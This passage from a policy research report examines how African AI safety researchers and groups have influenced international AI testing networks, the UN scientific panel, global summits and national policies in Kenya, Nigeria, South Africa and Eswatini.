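The fraud tasks are the clearest case of an African contribution that changed what an international body tested. But Singapore ran them on its own platform, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues therefore call Kenya's part in both tests "extractive collaboration", their term for work in which African participants supply labour or data while others control the resources and most of the design.

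That label seems too harsh. Canada, a rich country, did not run any models in the joint tests either, and it had a similar role translating and marking answers. Adan and colleagues accept that both countries may have chosen this division of work.

Secrecy was probably not the obstacle, at least in the second test, because both models were open for anyone to download and Singapore put the prompts and its testing software online. Gemma 2, the smaller model, would probably run on the kind of computer that Ireri and colleagues priced for mid-sized open models. A Kenyan team could therefore have repeated part of the test for a modest sum, if it had staff with the time and skills. The third test would be harder to repeat because one of its models was closed.

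Adan and colleagues suggest that each member should lead at least one part of a joint test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also want written terms that last several years. For example, leading a test on mobile-money fraud in East Africa would let Kenya decide what counts as failure.

### What the network does now

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The name leaves out "safety", and the network now focuses on how to test AI systems well.

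UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists general principles that members have agreed on. One is that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This concern is close to what Ireri and colleagues call the portability problem. Kenya may have helped to get the principle included, but so may Singapore, which led the test in ten languages, or any of the members that translated and marked answers.

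The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, having just finished its first guide to good practice for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide and three related papers by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. Kenya wrote none of them, although the French paper is about what to test when money, computing power and staff are short, and Kenya probably has more experience with this than any other member.

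Orembo calls Kenya's membership an encouraging first step, along with its communications regulator's scheme for supervising new AI applications. But Orembo thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems independently. In September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported Kenya's plans for a larger role in the region.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

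Representatives of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda advised on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Advisers can comment on a text without deciding its content, so their role is better evidence of access than of influence.

The report lists the global divide in AI research and development among its "systemic" risks, alongside the effects on jobs. This fits the concerns of African governments well. An adviser from Rwanda or Nigeria would have had good reason to ask for its inclusion, but so would advisers from many other countries, and there is no clear sign of who did.

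Ideas have moved more visibly from the report to African researchers and policymakers than in the other direction. Segun and colleagues borrowed the report's classes of risk for their white paper. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that policymakers and researchers heard the main findings of the 2026 edition at Daystar University in Kenya in September 2026.

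Africans have a larger presence on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI policy at the UN's technology office, read nearly all the applications. In February 2026 she said she believed eight Africans had been chosen, more than the four or five she had expected, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). She was speaking from memory and in a personal capacity. She also warned that including people does not always lead to change, though she was more hopeful about the UN.

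The panel presented a preliminary report at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. It concluded that AI risks fall more heavily on the Global South, because countries there have weaker protections, have little AI infrastructure of their own and depend on foreign technology. It also warned that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, Orembo writes.

Both points resemble arguments that Abungu, Ireri and their colleagues have made. The African members may well have pressed for these points, but researchers from Asia and Latin America make similar arguments, so the resemblance does not prove that the points came from Africa.

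Governments had less success in Geneva. The organisers focused the safety session on making national rules compatible, which left little time to discuss what "safety" should mean. A South African delegate asked for rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Orembo expects the secretariat to rely on background work from outside groups before the next meeting, in New York. African researchers could therefore do more by sending evidence beforehand than by speaking at the meeting.

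### The summits

The network grew out of the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Segun and colleagues write in their white paper that Kenya hosted an AI safety summit in 2024. This looks like a mistake, unless they meant a smaller event, because that year's main summit was in Seoul and the network first met in San Francisco.

Summits also help researchers meet each other. At the Paris summit in 2025, Okolo spoke to a researcher, apparently from ILINA, who wanted to build a database of AI incidents. Okolo thinks African cases are badly needed. When she searched existing databases for "Africa", she got results about African Americans. Iradukunda's paper on recording AI incidents in Africa appeared in 2026, though it may be unrelated to that conversation.

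#### The roundtable in India

The African safety groups were most visible at the India summit in February 2026, where ILINA and AI Safety South Africa held a one-hour roundtable on safe and trusted AI. Michelle Malonza of ILINA moderated it with a colleague. The speakers were Thigo, Okolo, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town and Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance.

Thigo was the bluntest about catastrophic risk, dismissing the chance of "an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa". He said the continent should redefine existential risk as harm to democracy and social harmony. He thought a few scientists could study AI systems that escape control, but that the other dangers were far more likely. Shock put disinformation ahead of extreme risks, as he had at the African Hub's launch, and singled out disinformation campaigns against women in politics during elections.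 He said one person can now build an AI agent to run such a campaign.

Thigo's view matters because he represents Kenya in the network, and most of the established institutes were set up to study the dangers he considers remote. It also fits Kenya's ten tasks, which deal with fraud, an already common problem. Thigo is right that a nuclear accident is unlikely in Africa, but this is a weak reason to leave the study of such dangers to others, because a disaster such as a pandemic could reach Africa from elsewhere.

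Thigo advised governments that buy AI systems to write safety tests and audits into their contracts, because companies are most willing to accept conditions while they are competing for the business. He also suggested guidebooks for officials who have to negotiate with companies much richer than their countries. Okolo said that sellers were bombarding African governments with products, many of them unnecessary, and that safety institutes would help officials judge these products.

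The speakers broadly agreed that African countries should cooperate, train more specialists and turn their AI strategies into policies. Thigo told governments to "stop competing", and said he was speaking out of frustration. Digital Watch records no joint statement or commitment from the session. Shock announced the launch that day of the African Compute Initiative, which will let researchers at other African universities use computers in Cape Town.

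Thigo, Kenya's envoy, said he had been discussing safety all day and had probably attended five global sessions. Only the roundtable focused on Africa. He clearly has access to the main discussions, but a country that relies on one person to attend them will struggle to follow up on what that person hears.

### Researchers abroad

Several of the best-known African researchers in this field, including Abungu and Okolo, work in Britain or the United States. Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote with Abungu in 2023 while she was an ILINA researcher, now has posts at Oxford and the Centre for AI Security and Access.

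The Centre for AI Security and Access, which Joanna Wiaterek co-founded, connects some of these people. Wiaterek and Adan wrote the study of who controls AI testing with five others, including researchers at Oxford and two at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Wiaterek also wrote the proposal for an African safety task force with Abungu and Okolo, and Kasaon, Jonas Kgomo and Grace Chege commented on it. The same few people therefore appear in Kenya's testing team, in ILINA and in research from abroad.

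Working abroad gives African researchers access that would be hard to get from Nairobi. Abungu and Okolo could publish their proposal through the Brookings Institution in Washington, where Okolo was a fellow. Okolo helped choose the UN panel. She worked on the African Union's AI strategy while she was a doctoral student, and helped draft Nigeria's national strategy from the United States. Her work on the two strategies is a stronger example of influence on texts than most of the summit appearances, because she took part in the drafting.

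Not all of this is talent that Africa has lost. Okolo is Nigerian-American and grew up in the United States, so African institutions gained her help without training her. Abungu, who is based in Cambridge, still runs a programme for young Africans.

Adan's move is closer to a real loss, because ILINA helped develop Adan, who now works mainly through a British university, though still on African problems. Others may follow, because ILINA and AI Safety Hub Nigeria both prepare people for places elsewhere. Researchers also have practical reasons to leave. Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, according to a UN estimate that Adan and colleagues cite.

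Whether this matters depends on the work. Okolo could help write a national strategy from another continent, and a good Kiswahili speaker could mark answers from London. But a government that wants to test AI systems itself needs people who stay long enough to run the tests and repeat them when a company updates its model. Kenya's team seems to have four people, so it would lose a quarter of its staff if one took a fellowship in Oxford.

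## How far have they influenced African governments?

No African government is known to have adopted a proposal on frontier AI risk from this community. A few of its members have helped write national documents or sit on official committees, and others meet officials often. But the policies governments have produced are mostly about privacy, bias, skills and children's safety. French, British and UN diplomacy often explains these policies better than the researchers' work does.

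Good evidence of influence would be a government adopting a group's submission, citing its research in an official document, appointing one of its researchers, or carrying out something it proposed. Carrying out a proposal is the strongest evidence, as long as nobody else was proposing the same thing. An appointment only shows that officials trust the researcher, since they may still ignore the advice.

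Similar wording is not enough to show influence. The AU's 2024 strategy promised a "centre of excellence on AI safety and security", and in 2026 Eswatini launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. There is no sign that the strategy led to Eswatini's centre, and governments around the world use the phrase "centre of excellence".

The researchers may also have had influence that isn't publicly recorded, because officials rarely say whose advice they took and may have heard it in private meetings.

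### What governments had done by 2025

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the widest measure of government activity. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces it, also co-leads the African Hub, so the index comes partly from the community whose influence is being assessed here. The first edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, and used evidence from 2021 to 2023. Only 11 of the 41 African states in it (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety. The researchers looked at government policies, government actions and the work of organisations outside government, and Kenya was the only African state active on all three.

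The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that five African states had adopted new measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria.

These five can't simply be added to the earlier 11, because Morocco may be in both groups. The summary of *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the white paper by Segun and colleagues, had already listed Morocco, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda and South Africa as five states with meaningful safety activity. If Morocco was among the first 11, the total is at most 15. The center also revised its measures between the two editions, so even that figure is rough.

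Most African government policies on AI are not legally binding. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives Africa an average index score of 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, against about 35 for the world. The center recorded 170 cases in which one of 39 African governments had a policy on a topic in the index, or about four per country. Only 21% of these, about 36, were legally binding. Governments had put about 66% of their policies on labour and skills into practice, but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

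The second edition is a poor test of the community's influence because its evidence stops two days after the African Hub opened, about a month after the white paper appeared, and more than four months before Ireri and colleagues published their paper on safety evaluations. Only ILINA's early papers and a few policy articles had much time to reach a government.

AI policy also grew in places where this community barely exists. Across the Global South, the average number of index topics covered by a country's policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions, and AI safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas worldwide. Three of the five African states with new safety measures, Côte d'Ivoire, Libya and Morocco, are in francophone or North Africa, where no frontier safety group is known to work.

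### What officials say and write about AI

Iluobe and Selvan examined documents from the governments that give AI the most attention. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements, dated 2023 to 2026, from ten states and the African Union (AU), along with the national strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for a computer to sort by topic.

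All 13 national documents strongly emphasise economic development. Nigeria's strategy ties AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with a remark by Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister: "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

Their ratings for safety vary much more.

| Safety rating | National strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
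|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

A government can receive a high rating without worrying about frontier AI, because the category also covers ethics, governance and ordinary risk management. Nigeria's strategy, for example, includes a formal method for assessing and categorising risks. When officials discuss danger, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased software, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

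They give a practical reason for this. A breach of privacy has a victim who can complain and often a regulator who can act, so politicians feel some pressure. Nobody in particular suffers yet from a gradual loss of human control over AI, and it is hard to say which ministry should deal with it.

This study is the best available evidence that arguments about catastrophic risk have not reached official texts, but it is small. It covers 35 statements, about three for each government, all from occasions when AI was the main subject. The researchers left out some material because of language, which could distort the results for countries such as Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire. They also do not report a second, independent rating of the documents, so another reader might have classified several countries differently.

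The ratings are also based on what governments say, and a government may do more or less than it says. Côte d'Ivoire is rated low in both columns, yet the Global Center credits it and four other states with new safety measures. Ethiopia's strategy is rated far higher than its leaders' speeches.

The finding that long-term risks are missing depends partly on how Iluobe and Selvan separated "proximate" from "structural" risks. Kenya's strategy covers "platform power" and "data colonialism", which are close to the worry about concentrated power, but Iluobe and Selvan count both as proximate. Loss of control over advanced systems is a clearer gap, because it is missing however the risks are classified.

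The essay also has ties to the community. Iluobe and Selvan thank Chinasa Okolo and Jonathan Shock for comments, along with people they met at an effective altruism conference in London. Most people in those circles already think that governments neglect AI safety, which may have influenced the essay. But its choice of countries probably makes African governments look better than they are, since most African states have no AI strategy.

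### Who started each initiative

The table lists seven recent policies and initiatives. "None known" means there is no public sign that the frontier safety groups or their members played a part.

| Initiative | Who started it | This community's part | Is it about frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's African AI safety initiative, September 2026 | Kenya's government, with momentum from talks with France | None known, though the envoy has met several researchers | Mainly about children |
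| Kenya's national AI policy, in preparation | Kenya's government | Orembo of Research ICT Africa is on the technical committee | Not yet clear |
| Nigeria's national AI strategy, 2025 | Nigeria's government | Okolo helped to draft it | Very little |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | South Africa's government | None known | Probably very little |
| Eswatini's AI safety and standards centre, October 2026 | The national standards authority and AICE Africa | None known | No |
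| Africa Public Interest AI Council, October 2026 | Unconfirmed; the Samawati Collective has some role | None known | No |
| Shared framework of six West African states, July 2026 | Niyel, an advocacy organisation | None known | No sign of it |

### Kenya

Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, announced the country's plan to lead on AI safety in Africa. According to Capital FM, he said the subject had gained momentum after President William Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a session on it at the France-Africa Summit in Nairobi. The plan mainly aims to protect children. Kenya is also working with several countries, including Australia and Britain, on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety.

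Thigo knows this community. At the February 2026 summit in India, he joined its roundtable and spoke at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance helped to found. But the account of the Kenyan plan mentions no researchers, and the plan's focus on children is closer to the talks with Macron than to anything the speakers stressed at the roundtable.

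French diplomacy is therefore the more likely explanation. Britain and Australia also work with Kenya in the international network of AI safety institutes, so the declaration could have come from contacts there.

A declaration on children could still affect frontier companies, since many of the chatbots that children use run on frontier models. It might, for example, include a request that companies test how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager who writes in Kiswahili. Such tests would be useful but have little to do with the mass-casualty risks that ILINA studies.

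Thigo already had his own view of what could go wrong. According to Digital Watch, he described bad outcomes for Africa at the February roundtable as systems that create dependence, take African data and concentrate the value elsewhere. That is closer to the language about data colonialism in Kenya's strategy than to anything in ILINA's syllabus.

The community's closest link with any government is Kenya's small testing team in the international network. Two of the team's four apparent members, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, seem to have co-written the paper by Ireri and colleagues. This is good evidence that researchers and officials work together on advanced AI. However, the team's first recorded contribution to a joint test was in February 2025, a year before the paper appeared, so the government work may have influenced the research at least as much as the reverse.

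Kenya's national AI policy may provide a clearer test. If the final text gave the country the power to test imported frontier systems, as Orembo wants, that would be a sign of influence, although other members of the technical committee could have wanted it too. Research ICT Africa belongs mostly to the wider responsible AI field, so a success by that organisation would not be ILINA's.

### Nigeria

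The strongest evidence that a researcher from this community shaped an official text comes from Nigeria, where Okolo helped draft the national strategy. Iluobe and Selvan give that strategy one of their two high ratings for safety.

It is hard to tell which parts of the strategy came from Okolo, because other people also drafted it and AI policies elsewhere often include a formal method for sorting risks. The strategy also shows the limits of this kind of influence, since it contains very little about catastrophic risk even though one of the best-connected people in the community took part. This may not have disappointed Okolo, whose priorities are broader than ILINA's.

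The Global Index has given Nigeria's government another reason to pay attention to the Global Center. Nigeria rose 42 places to 38th in the world and first in Africa, with a score of 45.93, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, welcomed the result as a sign of the government's deliberate efforts. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* attributes the ranking to Nigeria's work on AI literacy and children's rights.

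So far Tijani has used the index to praise what Nigeria had already done, and part of the country's 42-place rise may come from changes the center made to its measures. But as a minister who has boasted about the ranking, he has an incentive to protect it, so the index could influence future policy.

The UN agency UNESCO is an obvious rival influence. In June 2026 Nigeria's government launched a UNESCO report on the country's readiness for AI, and used the event to call Nigeria the best in Africa for AI governance (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance*). The Global Center built the index partly from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A government that followed UNESCO's advice closely would therefore tend to score well, even if none of its officials had read the center's research.

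A high score does not show that a government uses AI well. Kenya and Ghana rank third and fourth in Africa, but the center found documented cases of AI uses with unacceptable risks in both countries, as well as in Uganda.

### South Africa

South Africa has the best-established safety organisations on the continent, but there is no clear case of them influencing national policy. The government had published a Draft National AI Policy by April 2026. *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (Whitehead, 2026) calls the draft a turning point for organisations that develop, deploy or rely on AI. Neither AI Safety South Africa nor the African Hub is known to have had a proposal included in it. The hub had been open for only about six months, too short a time for much of its research to appear.

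South Africa ranks surprisingly low in the index, given that the index is produced there. 360 Mozambique reports that it is 77th in the world with a score of 29.68, below the world average. The article also ranks South Africa second in Africa, but that cannot be right, because the center's own list has Egypt second with 41.26. The score is based on evidence from before the draft policy, so South Africa may do better next time.

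The Global Center has the most regular access to officials. It is the secretariat of the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which brings together policymakers from South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda, India and Indonesia. Members held a closed-door discussion on AI infrastructure, regulation and safety at the India summit. GIZ also belongs to the network, so the Global Center would share credit for any policy that came out of it.

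The center also counts 16 appointments of its staff to national and regional advisory bodies and academic posts in 2025/26. That is a large number for a team of 13, though not all of them are government roles. The center says more than 30 publications cited the index that year, and it highlights citations by the governments of New Zealand and Australia.

The simplest way to settle the South African case would be for the government to publish the comments it received on the draft and the changes it made in response. Anyone could then check whether a passage on testing or frontier models came from Cape Town.

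### Eswatini's centre and the new council

Eswatini's AI safety centre is the closest example of a proposal being put into practice, because a government body has promised to test AI systems under African conditions. The Eswatini Standards Authority launched the centre in Mbabane on 27 October 2026 with AICE Africa, which provides AI training and technical help. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) describes a proposed laboratory that would judge systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions.

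Ireri and colleagues had asked for something similar eight months earlier. But nobody from their group appears in the reports of the launch, and the organisers give a different reason for the project. John Kamara, who runs AICE Africa, wants African institutions to be able to evaluate and improve the systems they depend on, which he calls "AI sovereignty". Omelo adds that the centre should help businesses adopt AI responsibly and protect consumers. Many people across the continent want to depend less on foreign assessments, so the overlap is weak evidence that Ireri's group influenced the project.

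The centre is not designed for frontier risks either. It will draw on the international standards ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives advice on managing AI risks. An auditor could use them to check that a bank keeps proper records and has someone responsible for its lending software, but not to find out whether the model behind the software could help someone design a pathogen.

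Most of the centre's work has yet to begin. It will first modernise the standards authority, using a new AI platform called EswasaOne, and then train auditors and regulators. The partners say that certification must wait for validated testing methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Researchers in Nairobi and Cape Town could help meet these needs, because they have studied how to design tests for African conditions. The partners plan a safety and standards summit in Mbabane in July 2027.

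The Africa Public Interest AI Council is different because its purpose is to influence governments from outside. It should not be confused with Smart Africa's Africa AI Council. Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, reports that the new council will examine how AI policies affect public participation, cultural representation and democracy before Kenya's 2027 election. Its members include John-Allan Namu. It will also advise governments on local languages and on who owns data, according to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

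These subjects overlap with the African Hub's work on disinformation. For groups that study catastrophic risk, though, the council is mainly a competitor for the attention of the same few officials, and its subjects are easier to explain to a politician facing an election.

### A case where outsiders did succeed

On 6 July 2026, the African advocacy group Niyel announced that six French-speaking West African countries had adopted a shared framework for governing AI. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Niyel led the effort and made the announcement alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI. This shows that an African organisation can persuade governments to adopt a text, and it is stronger evidence of influence than anything the frontier safety groups can yet show.

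Niyel's success may be partly due to the UN, since a meeting in Geneva gives governments a reason to announce something. Signing a shared framework is also easier than enforcing it, and nearly four-fifths of the African policies in the Global Index are not binding.

The frontier safety groups may have had less effect than Niyel partly because Niyel's main work is advocacy, whereas ILINA and AI Safety South Africa have mostly trained researchers and written papers. The white paper by Segun and colleagues is the community's broadest set of requests to governments, but it doesn't name the ministry that should carry out each one. ILINA made advising African policymakers a priority for its fellows only in 2026, and their projects were due to finish in November.
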